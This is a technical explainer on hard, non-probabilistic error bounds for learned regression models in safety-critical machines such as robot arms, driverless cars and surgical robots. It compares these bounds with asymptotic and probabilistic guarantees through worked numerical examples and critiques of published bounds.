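# Hard, Non-Probabilistic Error Bounds for Learned Regression Models in Safety-Critical Autonomous Agents

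## Learned predictions in autonomous agents and what a hard error bound is

In statistics and machine learning, regression means estimating a numerical quantity, such as a distance, a force or the next position of a car, from examples. A hard error bound for a regression model is an upper limit on how far the model's output can be from the true value. The limit is not probabilistic, but it is guaranteed only under stated assumptions. Such bounds matter most when a machine acts on the output without anyone checking it first.

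When a robot arm works around a glass vessel, gravity and the load in its gripper bend the arm, so the tool tip sits below the position calculated from the joint angles alone. This sag depends on posture and load in a way that is tedious to derive from first principles, so engineers measure it in many configurations and train a model to predict it. The controller corrects for the predicted sag and then decides how close to the glass the tool may go. If the model predicts 9 mm and the true sag is 14 mm, the tool hangs 5 mm lower than planned, so a planned clearance of 4 mm is not enough to keep it off the glass.

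Errors of this size are realistic. *AthenaZero* (2026) describes a light two-armed robot whose tool tip missed its commanded position by about 3 mm on average over 30 random postures, and by 12 mm with a 1.8 kg mass attached. Learned corrections are also in use. In *SCCRUB*, Kowalewski, Hajjafar and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 10,000 combinations of pose and load to compensate for a soft arm's bending, then had the arm scrub burnt ketchup off a glass plate.

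In driving, a learned model often predicts another vehicle's next position. Waymo (2024) reported that two of its driverless cars hit the same towed pickup truck a few minutes apart because the software mispredicted the motion of the truck, which hung at a persistent angle to the tow truck. Nobody was hurt. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a related fault in 300 of Cruise's driving systems, which in rare cases could mispredict how articulated vehicles move.

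One surgical example is injecting a drug under the retina. The robot in *Deep Learning-Enhanced Robotic Subretinal Injection with Real-Time Retinal Motion Compensation* (2025) uses a neural network to locate two retinal layers and steers a needle into the space between them. The cells of the lower layer are easy to damage.

In *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Regression*, Tosatto, Akrour and Peters (2020) called for "hard (non-probabilistic) bounds of the error" in critical data-driven algorithms. They objected that the usual error analyses help to tune a model but do not give an upper limit on its error. They expected the agents that need such bounds to include "autonomous surgeons, self-driving cars or autonomous manipulators". The paper appeared in the journal *Stats* in late December 2020, and a preprint from that January made the same call.

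### The regression function and the prediction error

Write x for the input, which for the arm means the joint angles and the load. The regression function f gives the true output f(x), here the sag in millimetres that a perfect instrument would read. Nobody knows f. The engineers have a noisy dataset of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), with

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

where the noise εᵢ is whatever the instrument, vibration and so on added to the i-th reading. Statisticians usually take the noise to be random with mean zero, which makes f(x) the average reading at x. A training procedure turns the dataset into a model f̂, and the prediction error at x is |f̂(x) − f(x)|. It is a separate number for each input, and since f is unknown, no one can simply compute it.

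The standard way to take this error apart is to imagine many datasets. Suppose that the engineers repeated the whole measurement campaign a hundred times and trained a model each time. At a posture where the true sag is 12 mm, the hundred predictions average 10 mm and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The gap of 2 mm between the average prediction and the truth is the bias. The square of the scatter, 1 mm², is the variance. If the engineers then compare the predictions with fresh readings y whose noise has standard deviation σ, the expected squared gap is

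E[(y − f̂(x))²] = bias² + variance + σ².

The cross terms vanish because the scatter averages to zero and the noise in the fresh reading is independent of the model. With σ = 0.5 mm, the sum is 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25 mm². Measurement noise in the training data changes the fitted model and so contributes to the variance. Noise in the fresh reading adds the 0.25 mm² term, which the prediction error as defined above leaves out.

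These terms are averages over hypothetical datasets, but the robot runs one model, trained once, and that model can be 4 mm off at a posture where the bias is 2 mm. Tosatto and colleagues later proved a bound on the bias of one simple kernel method, but a bound on the bias alone does not bound the prediction error.

### What makes a bound hard

The assumptions behind a hard bound have to settle which functions f might be and what the noise might have done. Call the set of allowed functions F and the set of allowed noise sequences W. A number b(x), which one must be able to calculate from the data and the assumed constants, is a hard error bound at x if

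|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ b(x)

for every f in F and every noise sequence in W that together could have produced the observed data. The important words are "for every". The inequality has to survive the most awkward function and the most awkward noise that the assumptions let through, however unlikely anyone thinks they are.

A probabilistic error bound can look almost the same on paper. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, work with statements of the form

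P[ |f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ η(x) for all x ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where η(x) is the limit, δ is a small number that the user picks, and the probability is over the noise in the data. (Their version also covers all dataset sizes at once.) With δ = 0.01, picture a hundred copies of the arm, each with its own noisy training data. The statement tolerates a failure of the limit in about one of them, and the formula does not identify which. Matschek, Bethge and Findeisen (2023), in *Safe Machine-Learning-supported Model Predictive Force and Motion Control in Robotics*, offer safety guarantees of this stochastic kind for a controller that uses a learned model of contact forces, with the handling of fragile objects among the tasks they have in view.

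An asymptotic statement has another form: |f̂ₙ(x) − f(x)| → 0 as the number of data points n grows without limit. This is useful to know about a method, but it doesn't give an error bound in millimetres for a robot arm with 5,000 measurements.

A hard error bound is conditional on its assumptions. If f is in F and the noise is in W, then the error is at most b(x). If play in a worn joint makes the sag jump at a certain load, but F contains only functions without jumps, the true sag may violate the bound, and the calculation would not reveal this. Tosatto and colleagues fairly wrote that the older analyses cannot limit the error "with absolute certainty", but the certainty of their own bound also depends on assumptions.

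Like a typical hard bound, the probabilistic bounds of Teutsch and colleagues assume a known limit on the complexity of f. The two kinds of bound differ in what they assume about the noise. A hard bound requires a limit on the noise's size but no assumption about its distribution. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* that a hard bound therefore remains valid when the noise is biased, correlated from one reading to the next, or even adversarial, whereas the common probabilistic bounds do not. However, Teutsch and colleagues call the existing hard bounds overly conservative, meaning valid but much larger than the error they limit. If the bound on the sag error is 50 mm when the real error is 2 mm, the arm stays safe but never gets near enough to the glass to be useful.

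### Lipschitz constant, bounded noise and worst-case interval

Without some restriction on f there is no hard bound at all. A function that may do anything between two measured points may be a metre off there. The most common simple restriction is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′| for all inputs x and x′.

No straight line through two points on the graph of f may be steeper than L, so the curve can have corners but no jumps. When f has several inputs, L depends on how one measures the distance between two input points, for instance by adding up the absolute differences between their coordinates.

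A numerical example can hold the arm in one posture and vary only the load. The averages for AthenaZero rise from 3 mm to 12 mm over 1.8 kg, or 5 mm per kilogram. A Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest stretch, which may exceed this average slope, so the example assumes that the engineers can justify L = 8 mm per kilogram.

Bounded noise, which Lahr and colleagues call point-wise bounded noise, is the assumption that no reading is off by more than a known amount, |εᵢ| ≤ ε̄ for every i. This excludes Gaussian noise, the usual assumption in statistics, because Gaussian noise occasionally exceeds any fixed limit. The assumption fits best when someone can vouch for an instrument's tolerance. For example, if ε̄ is 0.5 mm, every reading is within 0.5 mm of the true value.

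Now suppose the data consist of two readings, 8.0 mm of sag at 1.0 kg and 11.0 mm at 1.5 kg, and the arm picks up 1.25 kg. The true sag at 1.0 kg is between 7.5 and 8.5 mm. The sag can change by at most 8 × 0.25 = 2 mm over the next 0.25 kg, so the first reading puts the sag at 1.25 kg between 5.5 and 10.5 mm. By the same reasoning, the second reading puts it between 8.5 and 13.5 mm. Both bounds hold, so the sag is between 8.5 and 10.5 mm.

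That range is the worst-case interval, the set of outputs at x that are consistent with the data and the assumptions. Lahr and colleagues define its ends as the smallest and largest values f(x) can take over all allowed functions and noise sequences that together reproduce the data. They limit the complexity of f, whereas the example limits its slope, but the definition is the same.

Half the width of the interval, here 1 mm, is the smallest hard bound that any prediction can have. One allowed function passes through 8.5 mm at this load and another passes through 10.5 mm, and both fit the data perfectly, so any prediction is at least 1 mm away from one of them. A model that outputs the midpoint, 9.5 mm, attains the 1 mm bound, while a model that outputs 9.0 mm has a hard bound of 1.5 mm. Better training cannot lower the bound below 1 mm without more data or tighter assumptions. For the glass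 vessel, the controller should therefore plan for a sag of 10.5 mm.

### Robustness and test accuracy

People often take two other properties of a model for a hard error bound. One is robustness, which means that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. It concerns the model f̂ alone. A model that outputs 10 mm for every posture and load is as robust as a model can be, and it is 20 mm wrong wherever the true sag is 30 mm. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, draw the same line: tools such as CROWN, which verify a trained network, limit how its output moves when the input shifts, whereas their own bounds limit the gap between the network and an unknown function that shows itself only through data. The implication does run in the other direction. If the prediction error is at most b at every input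 and f has Lipschitz constant L, then

|f̂(x) − f̂(x′)| ≤ 2b + L·|x − x′|,

so an accurate model of a smooth function cannot be wildly sensitive.

The other property is a good test score. Barjini and Mattila (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Kinematic Modeling of Flexible Manipulators Using Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion*, built a system similar to the sagging arm, a hydraulically driven steel beam 4.5 m long with a payload at its end. Five inexpensive motion sensors gave a rough estimate of the tip's position, and a small neural network learned to correct that estimate from laser-tracker measurements. On the 30% of the data held back for testing, the correction cut the root mean square error in height, a measure of typical size, from 38.6 mm to 0.41 mm. The largest height error in the same test was 1.56 mm, nearly four times the typical one, so a controller that relied on the 0.41 mm figure and left 1 mm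 of clearance could have touched the glass during the test.

The 1.56 mm figure is also not a hard bound, because it is only the largest error among about 25,000 samples taken one millisecond apart. If the data were split randomly into training and test sets, roughly nine in ten test samples had a training sample within a millisecond of them, which makes the test easy. The later trials on the machine used payloads of 0, 20 and 40 kg at two speeds, and no test score limits the error at 60 kg or at a speed outside that range. Many papers report even less. Kowalewski and colleagues give a mean error of 7.0 mm for their scrubbing arm but no maximum, and *Real-time Deformation-aware Control for Autonomous Robotic Subretinal Injection under iOCT Guidance* (2024) gives average depth errors for the needle tip and the retinal layers in pig eyes. The 2025 injection robot uses a more careful method.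 Before the needle goes further, the system compares the largest gap so far between the predicted and true positions of the upper layer with a preset threshold. This check is sensible, but it only covers errors that have already happened.

Test data can reveal a false assumption, which the bound itself cannot do. In the example with two readings, the bound puts the model's output of 9.5 mm within 1 mm of the truth, and the noise limit puts any new reading within 0.5 mm of the truth, so a reading at 1.25 kg should differ from the model's output by at most 1.5 mm. If the engineers hang 1.25 kg on the arm and read 11.3 mm, a difference of 1.8 mm, then the slope limit or the noise limit is wrong, and the bound is void until they find out which.

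## Why asymptotic and probabilistic analyses do not bound a single prediction

The case that Tosatto and colleagues make for hard bounds comes down to four steps:

1. Machines will act on learned predictions in settings where a wrong one can injure someone.
2. Nobody can guarantee how such a machine behaves without a limit on its prediction error.
3. Asymptotic and probabilistic analyses do not give a certain limit.
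4. So critical applications need hard bounds.

The opening claim is hardly in dispute, since learned predictions already steer cars on public roads. Whether a guarantee on behaviour requires a bound on the error depends on the controller. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020), which studies controllers that act on a learned estimate of the system's state, assumes that uniform error bounds, meaning bounds that hold at every input at once, are "necessary for robust guarantees". The remaining claim, that the older analyses do not bound a single prediction, is mathematical, and it is true of asymptotic analysis. It is also literally true of probabilistic analysis, but there it supports the conclusion less well than it seems to.

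### Rosenblatt's formula for the bias

The Nadaraya-Watson estimator predicts by taking a weighted average of the observed outputs:

f̂(x) = Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h) yᵢ / Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

K is the kernel, a function that is largest at zero and falls off equally on both sides, for example K(u) = exp(−u²). The bandwidth h sets how far from x a reading can be and still get much weight. The two readings from the arm are 8.0 mm of sag at 1.0 kg and 11.0 mm at 1.5 kg. For a prediction at 1.1 kg with a bandwidth of 0.3 kg, their weights are exp(−(0.1/0.3)²) = 0.89 and exp(−(0.4/0.3)²) = 0.17, so the predicted sag is their weighted average, 8.5 mm.

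An average over a neighbourhood is generally not the value at its centre, so the estimator has a bias. The statistician Murray Rosenblatt worked out its size in 1969 for a single input variable, and Tosatto and colleagues describe his analysis as still the main reference. Suppose there are so many readings that the sums turn into integrals, and write p(x) for the input density, which measures how thickly the data lie around x. For small h,

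f(x + hu) ≈ f(x) + hu f′(x) + ½h²u² f″(x) and p(x + hu) ≈ p(x) + hu p′(x).

A reading at x + hu gets weight K(u)p(x + hu). Multiply out and average, and the terms with a single u cancel because the kernel is symmetric. The u² terms remain:

bias ≈ h² · [½ f″(x) + f′(x)p′(x)/p(x)] · ∫u²K(u)du / ∫K(u)du.

The f″ term arises because the average of a curved function differs from its value at the midpoint. The other term arises when the data are denser on one side of x, which pulls the average toward the values on that side. For K(u) = exp(−u²), the ratio of the two integrals is ½.

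The derivation assumes independent inputs, a twice-differentiable f, a positive and differentiable density, and a bandwidth h that shrinks to zero while n·h grows without limit. The approximation omits a remainder that shrinks faster than h², and the formula does not bound that remainder at h = 0.3.

One of Tosatto and colleagues' test functions, f(x) = log cosh(60x)/60, shows how large the remainder can be. It is almost the V shape |x|, with the corner rounded off over a distance of about 1/60. They draw the inputs from a peaked Laplace distribution, but a flat density is easier to check by hand, because p′ = 0 and the formula reduces to h²f″(x)/4, with f″(x) = 60/cosh²(60x). The true bias with unlimited data is the kernel-weighted average of f around x, minus f(x), which one can compute by integration.

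| Bandwidth h | Input x | Rosenblatt's formula | True bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.158 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.088 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.0135 | 0.0091 |
| 0.003 | 0 | 0.000135 | 0.000134 |

At x = 0 and h = 0.3 the formula is more than eight times too high because it treats the V as the parabola 30x², which fits only at the tip. At x = 0.3 the parabola equals 2.7, while the real function equals 0.29. At x = 0.1 the function is locally straight, so the formula gives almost no bias. But the other arm of the V lies well within the bandwidth and pulls the average up by 0.088, more than two thousand times the formula's value, so the formula cannot be used as a bound there.

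The formula becomes accurate as h shrinks, as the last row shows, but fewer readings are then available to average. With 5,000 readings spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 1,500 lie within one bandwidth of x = 0 at h = 0.3, and about 15 at h = 0.003. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, as in Tosatto and colleagues' simulations, averaging 15 readings leaves an error of about 0.013, a hundred times the bias that the formula accurately predicts at this bandwidth.

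Tosatto and colleagues found that the formula most often gives too small a value near the edge of the data. For example, if f(x) = x and the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, naively applying the formula at x = 0 gives zero, since f″ = 0 and p′ = 0. But every reading lies to the right of that point, so with h = 0.3 the estimator is 0.17 too high. Rosenblatt's assumptions exclude this point because the density jumps there. For the arm, though, the edge of the data is the heaviest load anyone measured, where a good prediction matters a great deal.

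Statisticians also use asymptotic results to build confidence intervals. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which ignores bias. The bias scales like h² and the variance like 1/(nh), so if h minimises the worst mean squared error, the worst-case bias is exactly half a standard error. With that bias, the 95% interval covers the truth only 92.1% of the time. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2016) replaces 1.96 with 2.18 in this case, which restores 95% coverage but still leaves the truth outside the interval one time in twenty. This correction requires a limit on the curvature of f, and *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) calls it fundamental that data cannot supply such a limit.

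### What the probability in a Gaussian-process bound ranges over

Probabilistic bounds for finite data are much stronger than this. *Tessellation Localized Transfer learning for nonparametric regression* (2026), for example, restates high-probability bounds on the largest error of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator over all inputs. In robotics and control, such bounds usually come from Gaussian-process regression.

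A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user picks a kernel k(x, x′) that specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together, and after n readings Bayes' rule gives a mean and a standard deviation at every x:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

K is now the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each of them, y lists the readings, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the assumed noise variance. If there is only one reading y₁, k(x, x) = 1, and ρ is the kernel value between x and that reading's input, the formulas simplify to μ = ρy₁/(1 + λ) and σ² = 1 − ρ²/(1 + λ). Far from that input, ρ is near zero, so the prediction μ approaches 0 and σ approaches 1.

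The error bounds then take the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved two versions that look alike and mean different things.

In one version, f itself is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Given the data, f(x) then has a normal distribution around μ(x), and the probability of a miss at one input, meaning that f(x) lies more than β standard deviations from μ(x), is at most exp(−β²/2). The probability of at least one miss among 1,000 inputs is at most 1,000 times this bound. Setting that total to 0.001 gives β = √(2 ln 10⁶) = 5.3, compared with 3.7 for a single input. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) extends this to a continuous range of inputs by laying a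 grid over it and using Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps, and tests the result on a simulated robot arm.

Here the one failure in 1,000 is counted over imaginary arms, each with its own random sag function, but the engineers have only one arm. If their kernel makes smooth curves typical and the real arm's curve has a kink from a loose joint, then the real sag function is extremely rare under the assumed distribution, and the theorem does not rule out the bound failing for it every time.

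The other version fixes f and requires only that its function-space norm, a measure of complexity relative to the kernel, is at most a known number B. The probability is then over the measurement noise alone. This is much closer to a hard bound, because it holds for every f within that limit. Neither version is a special case of the other, since, as Srinivas and colleagues note, a function sampled from the Gaussian process has infinite norm with probability one.

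The early bounds of this kind were very wide. The one in Srinivas and colleagues has β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ), where t is the number of readings and γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much t readings can reveal about f. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, reduced this to

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R is the scale of the noise. Put in B = 1, R = 1, γ = 10, t = 100 and δ = 0.001. The older formula gives β ≈ 2,140 and the newer one β ≈ 7. With k(x, x) at most 1, a function of norm 1 never exceeds 1 anyway, so the older bound adds nothing until σ(x) has fallen below about 1/2,000.

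*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) replaces γ, which is awkward to compute, with a term that comes directly from the dataset. According to Teutsch and colleagues, a bound in Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis is tighter than these, and their own bounds were even tighter in every scenario where they compared the two.

People often replace β with a convenient number because the bounds are wide. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying only the settings that its error bound marks as safe. With the common choice β = 2, the true function fell outside the bounds in a significant proportion of cases, and some of these errors led the algorithm to try unsafe settings.

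The rigorous formulas can also fail if the kernel is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions and, for each, 10,000 datasets of 50 noisy readings. With the correct kernel, the bound held in every repetition, even at δ = 0.1, which would have allowed 1,000 failures per function. They then assumed that outputs stay related over a distance of 0.5 when the true distance was 0.2. The bound failed more often than allowed for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1, and for 13 at δ = 0.0001, which allows only one failure per function.

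In the same experiment, the wrong kernel caused no excess failures when Fiedler and colleagues generated the test functions in the standard way, as sums of kernel functions. Running only that simulation would have made the mistake look harmless.

### What the bounds assume about the noise

A bound that treats f as fixed gets its probability only from the noise, so its guarantee depends on the assumptions about the noise. The usual assumptions are that the noise averages to zero, that each reading's noise is independent of the others (or at least unpredictable from the earlier ones), and that it has light tails, meaning that large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. Biased noise breaks the first assumption, and correlated noise breaks the second.

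Suppose the engineers take 100 readings at one posture, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 mm, and average them. Under the usual assumptions, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, and an interval of ±0.16 mm misses the true sag one time in 1,000. But if the laser tracker sits 1 mm too high, the interval misses nearly every time, and more readings make a miss even more likely because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

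Suppose instead that the tracker is right on average but its errors drift slowly, so that any two readings have a correlation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the average is then 0.5 × √((1 + 99 × 0.1)/100) = 0.165 mm, over three times the assumed figure, and the same interval misses 32% of the time. Teutsch and colleagues prove a bound that allows for correlation if the user can supply an upper limit on it, but they still assume that the mean of the noise is known.

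Choosing a small δ loosens the bound only a little when the noise has light tails. Teutsch and colleagues also give a bound for noise about which the user knows only the variance. For a grid of 1,000 points and δ = 0.001, ignoring small correction terms, the multiplier on the noise term is 5.5 for light-tailed noise and 1,414 when only the variance is known. They acknowledge that their variance-only bound easily becomes very large as the grid gets finer, and they suggest a weaker bound, valid at one input at a time, as a practical substitute.

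Probabilistic bounds often give narrower intervals than hard bounds in return for their extra assumptions, but not always. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) reports a test with strong noise in which the tightest hard interval averaged 20 units wide and the Gaussian-process interval 1,090. Doubling B, the assumed limit on the function's complexity, widened the hard interval to 24 and the Gaussian-process interval to 2,158. The Gaussian-process interval nearly doubled, as one would expect if B dominates β, since B multiplies σ(x) directly.

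### Ten predictions a second

Suppose all the assumptions hold and the interval at any one input misses the true value one time in 1,000. A controller that uses ten predictions a second uses 36,000 an hour, so the expected number of misses is 36 an hour. This holds even if the misses are dependent, because expected values add. If they are independent, the chance of no miss in the first 70 seconds is about one half.

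A trained model's misses are correlated. The model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so its prediction error there is also the same. An arm that holds one posture for ten minutes makes 6,000 predictions, and either all of them miss or none do. The average of 36 misses an hour per arm could come from a fleet of 1,000 arms in which 999 never miss and one misses on all 36,000 of its predictions.

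Whether misses cluster matters because physical systems tolerate isolated errors. An arm with some inertia barely moves in a tenth of a second, so suppose that it takes three misses in a row to bring the tool into the glass. If misses are independent, the chance that any particular three predictions in a row all miss is one in a billion, which at 36,000 predictions an hour means one such run in about 28,000 hours. If misses cluster as in the fleet example, three in a row are almost as common as one, and the controller's tolerance of single errors does not help. A run of 36 misses lasts 3.6 seconds, long enough to break the vessel.

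Uniform bounds avoid much of this build-up of risk over repeated predictions, but they require a larger β. If |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) holds for all x together with probability 0.999, then a given arm has a 0.1% chance of having drawn a dataset for which the bound fails somewhere. Otherwise it has no misses, however many predictions it makes. Retraining every night would add a new 0.1% chance each time, but the bounds of Chowdhury and Gopalan and of Teutsch and colleagues hold for all dataset sizes at once, so they cover a model that keeps adding readings. The repeated-use problem is therefore most serious for bounds that hold at one input at a time and for conformal prediction, which calibrates its intervals on held-out data and, in its basic form, gives a probability for one new prediction.

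### The reply from failure rates

Safety engineers may find the demand for certainty odd, because they rate relays, brakes and aircraft engines by failures per hour and accept rates above zero. They could treat a probabilistic bound as another component with a failure rate and try to make that rate small enough.

If the error distribution is known, making misses far rarer requires only a moderately wider interval. Suppose that the target is one miss in ten million hours of operation. At 36,000 predictions an hour, the allowed probability per prediction is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹². If the error has a normal distribution with a known standard deviation and no bias, an interval of ±7.0 standard deviations meets this target. That is roughly double the ±3.3 needed for one miss in 1,000 predictions, and it makes misses several hundred million times rarer. If the engineers know only the variance, Chebyshev's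 inequality requires an interval of about ±600,000 standard deviations.

The reply therefore depends on the tails of the distribution, and nobody can check by measurement that a normal distribution holds out to seven standard deviations. If 5,000 readings contain no outlier, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that outliers are rarer than about one in 1,700. Any stronger claim has to come from theory or an untested assumption. The same is true of a hard bound, because 5,000 readings within 0.5 mm do not prove that the noise never exceeds 0.5 mm.

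A simple inequality puts the two kinds of bound on the same footing:

probability of a miss ≤ δ + probability that an assumption is false.

A hard bound has δ = 0. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a joint is worn or the tracker is misaligned, and that fault breaks the assumptions of both bounds, then a hard bound and a probabilistic bound with δ = 10⁻⁹ are, for practical purposes, equally safe. The hard bound is safer when the fault breaks only the probabilistic bound's assumptions. For example, if a tracker drifts by up to 0.4 mm within its 0.5 mm tolerance, its errors are no longer independent with zero mean, but |εᵢ| ≤ 0.5 mm still holds.

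The argument from failure rates therefore holds when there is good physical reason to trust the noise distribution and the probability refers to the same kind of event as the failure rate. Teutsch and colleagues note that a normal distribution describes thermal noise in resistors well. For a force sensor whose error is mostly thermal noise and whose calibration is checked regularly, a probabilistic bound may be the better choice if it is narrower than the hard bound. A manufacturer of 1,000 arms can also accept a uniform bound at δ = 10⁻⁶, because the expected number of arms with a bad dataset is then 0.001.

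A probabilistic bound fails when the error has no stable frequency, for example when a technician mounts the tracker crookedly or someone tampers with the readings. It also fails when the probability is an average over many robot arms but the person at risk stands next to the same one every day. In these cases engineers need a limit that does not depend on how often each kind of error occurs, and this part of Tosatto and colleagues' argument still holds.

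## The weak Lipschitz bound on the bias of kernel regression

Rosenblatt's formula only approximates the bias of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, but Tosatto and colleagues proved a bound on it. Their bound holds at any bandwidth with unlimited data and requires no derivatives of the regression function. The only earlier bound they knew of required evenly spaced inputs on an interval.

### Conditions on the function, the density and the kernel

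Fix the input x at which the model predicts. The weak Lipschitz condition says that there is a number L such that

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L·|x − z| for every other input z.

The weak Lipschitz condition limits the slope only between x and each other input, whereas an ordinary Lipschitz constant limits it between every pair of inputs. The graph of f must stay inside a bow tie centred on (x, f(x)), but within the bow tie it can take any shape, including one with jumps. Suppose the true sag is 8 mm at 1.0 kg, and a worn joint makes it jump from 7.5 to 10.5 mm at 1.5 kg. Because of the jump, the curve has no Lipschitz constant. The weak condition still holds at 1.0 kg, because the jump stays within the ±4 mm that L = 8 mm per kilogram allows at that distance. It fails at 1.49 kg, where the sag changes by 3 mm over the next 0.01 kg and L would have to be at least 300 mm per kilogram.

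The input density p has to satisfy a similar condition on its logarithm:

|log p(x) − log p(z)| ≤ Lₚ·|x − z|.

This means that at distance r from x the density lies between p(x)·exp(−Lₚr) and p(x)·exp(Lₚr). A flat density has Lₚ = 0, and a Laplace density with scale s has Lₚ = 1/s. The normal density has no finite constant on the whole line, because its logarithm is quadratic, but it has one on any bounded interval. For such cases the theorem requires the condition only on a region D around x, as long as the density outside D never exceeds p(x).

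The kernel must be non-negative and symmetric, and for several inputs it must be a product of one-dimensional kernels. It must also decay fast enough that its product with exp(Lₚr) has a finite integral. The Gaussian kernel exp(−u²), the box kernel (constant within one bandwidth and zero beyond) and the triangle kernel (falling linearly to zero at one bandwidth) all qualify. The noise must have zero mean, but its size does not matter because it averages out with unlimited data.

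### From a ratio of integrals to a bound

With unlimited data the sums in the estimator become integrals, and the bias is

∫ K((z − x)/h)·[f(z) − f(x)]·p(z) dz / ∫ K((z − x)/h)·p(z) dz.

To limit this ratio, Tosatto and colleagues make the numerator as large as the conditions allow and the denominator as small. In the numerator, |f(z) − f(x)| is at most L·|z − x| and p(z) is at most p(x)·exp(Lₚ|z − x|). In the denominator, p(z) is at least p(x)·exp(−Lₚ|z − x|). The unknown value p(x) then cancels, and with r = z − x the result is

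|bias| ≤ L · ∫ K(r/h)·|r|·exp(Lₚ|r|) dr / ∫ K(r/h)·exp(−Lₚ|r|) dr.

For one input and the kernel exp(−u²), both integrals have closed forms. Substitute r = hu and write a = Lₚh/2. Since both integrands are symmetric, integrating from 0 to ∞ is enough. Completing the square, −u² + 2au = a² − (u − a)², gives

∫ u·exp(−u² + 2au) du = ½ + a·(√π/2)·exp(a²)·(1 + erf a),

∫ exp(−u² − 2au) du = (√π/2)·exp(a²)·(1 − erf a).

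Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 at a = 0 towards 1. Dividing the two and restoring the factor L·h gives

|bias| ≤ L·h·[exp(−a²)/√π + a(1 + erf a)] / (1 − erf a).

For a flat density, a = 0 and the bound is L·h/√π, or about 0.56·L·h. With L = 1 and h = 0.3, the bound is 0.169. If Lₚ = 2 with the same L and h, then a = 0.3 and erf a = 0.329. The bound rises to 0.3 × (0.516 + 0.399)/0.671 = 0.41. For the arm, with L = 8 mm per kilogram, a bandwidth of 0.3 kg and evenly spread loads, the bias is at most 1.35 mm.

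The bound for a flat density cannot be lowered. When f(x) = |x| and the prediction is made at 0, every reading lies above the true value by exactly its distance from 0, so each inequality in the numerator becomes an equality and the bias is h/√π. The bias of 0.17 that Rosenblatt's formula missed for f(x) = x at the edge of the data also equals the theorem's bound.

Readers should evaluate the paper's integrals instead of using its simplified formula for points far from an edge. For a flat density, that formula gives L·h/(2√π), which is half the correct value. At h = 0.3 and L = 1 it gives 0.085, but the bias is 0.169 for |x| and 0.158 for the paper's log cosh test function. The formula for points at an edge agrees with the integrals, and by symmetry it is also correct in the interior. A caption also wrongly states that the triangle kernel has no finite bound when the density is flat, because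 the closed form divides by zero in that case. The integrals give L·h/3 for the triangle kernel and L·h/2 for the box kernel.

### When the range of the function is known

The bound above requires both conditions on the whole range of the inputs. A second version relaxes this if the user knows a number M such that no two values of f differ by more than M. The weak Lipschitz condition then has to hold only on a region G around x, inside D. Beyond a distance of M/L, or outside G, the proof replaces L·|r| by M. This version is useful when a jump in f would make L very large but the size of the jump is known. It also keeps the bound useful at large bandwidths, since L·h grows without limit while the bias can never exceed M.

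The proof of this version uses p(z) ≤ p(x) for readings outside G, but the assumptions guarantee this only outside D, which may be larger. As a result, the printed inequality can fail. For example, let f be 0 within a distance of 0.6 from x = 0 and M beyond that, and let the density grow like exp(2|z|) on the interval from −3 to 3. With h = 0.3, the true bias is 1.2% of M, while the printed bound, with L = 0 on G, is 0.64% of M. Keeping the factor exp(Lₚ|r|) in the part of the integral inside D but outside G repairs the proof and raises the bound to 2.4% of M. This problem does not arise when G and D are the same region.

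### Where the slack comes from

Under a Laplace density with Lₚ = 2, the bias of |x| at 0 with h = 0.3 is 0.14, about a third of the theorem's 0.41. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the theorem has to cover every density with the same Lₚ, and a Laplace density centred on x keeps the bias low by putting most of the data close to x. The worst density is as low as the condition allows near x and then jumps to the highest level allowed farther out, which is possible because the log-Lipschitz condition is also weak. Computed numerically, the bias in this worst case is 0.22.

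The remaining gap, from 0.22 to 0.41, comes from the proof. Its numerator assumes that the density rises away from x and its denominator assumes that it falls, and no single density does both. The cost of this mismatch grows quickly with the bandwidth:

| Bandwidth h | Bound from the theorem | Largest bias the conditions allow | Bias of \|x\| at 0, Laplace density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.053 |
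| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
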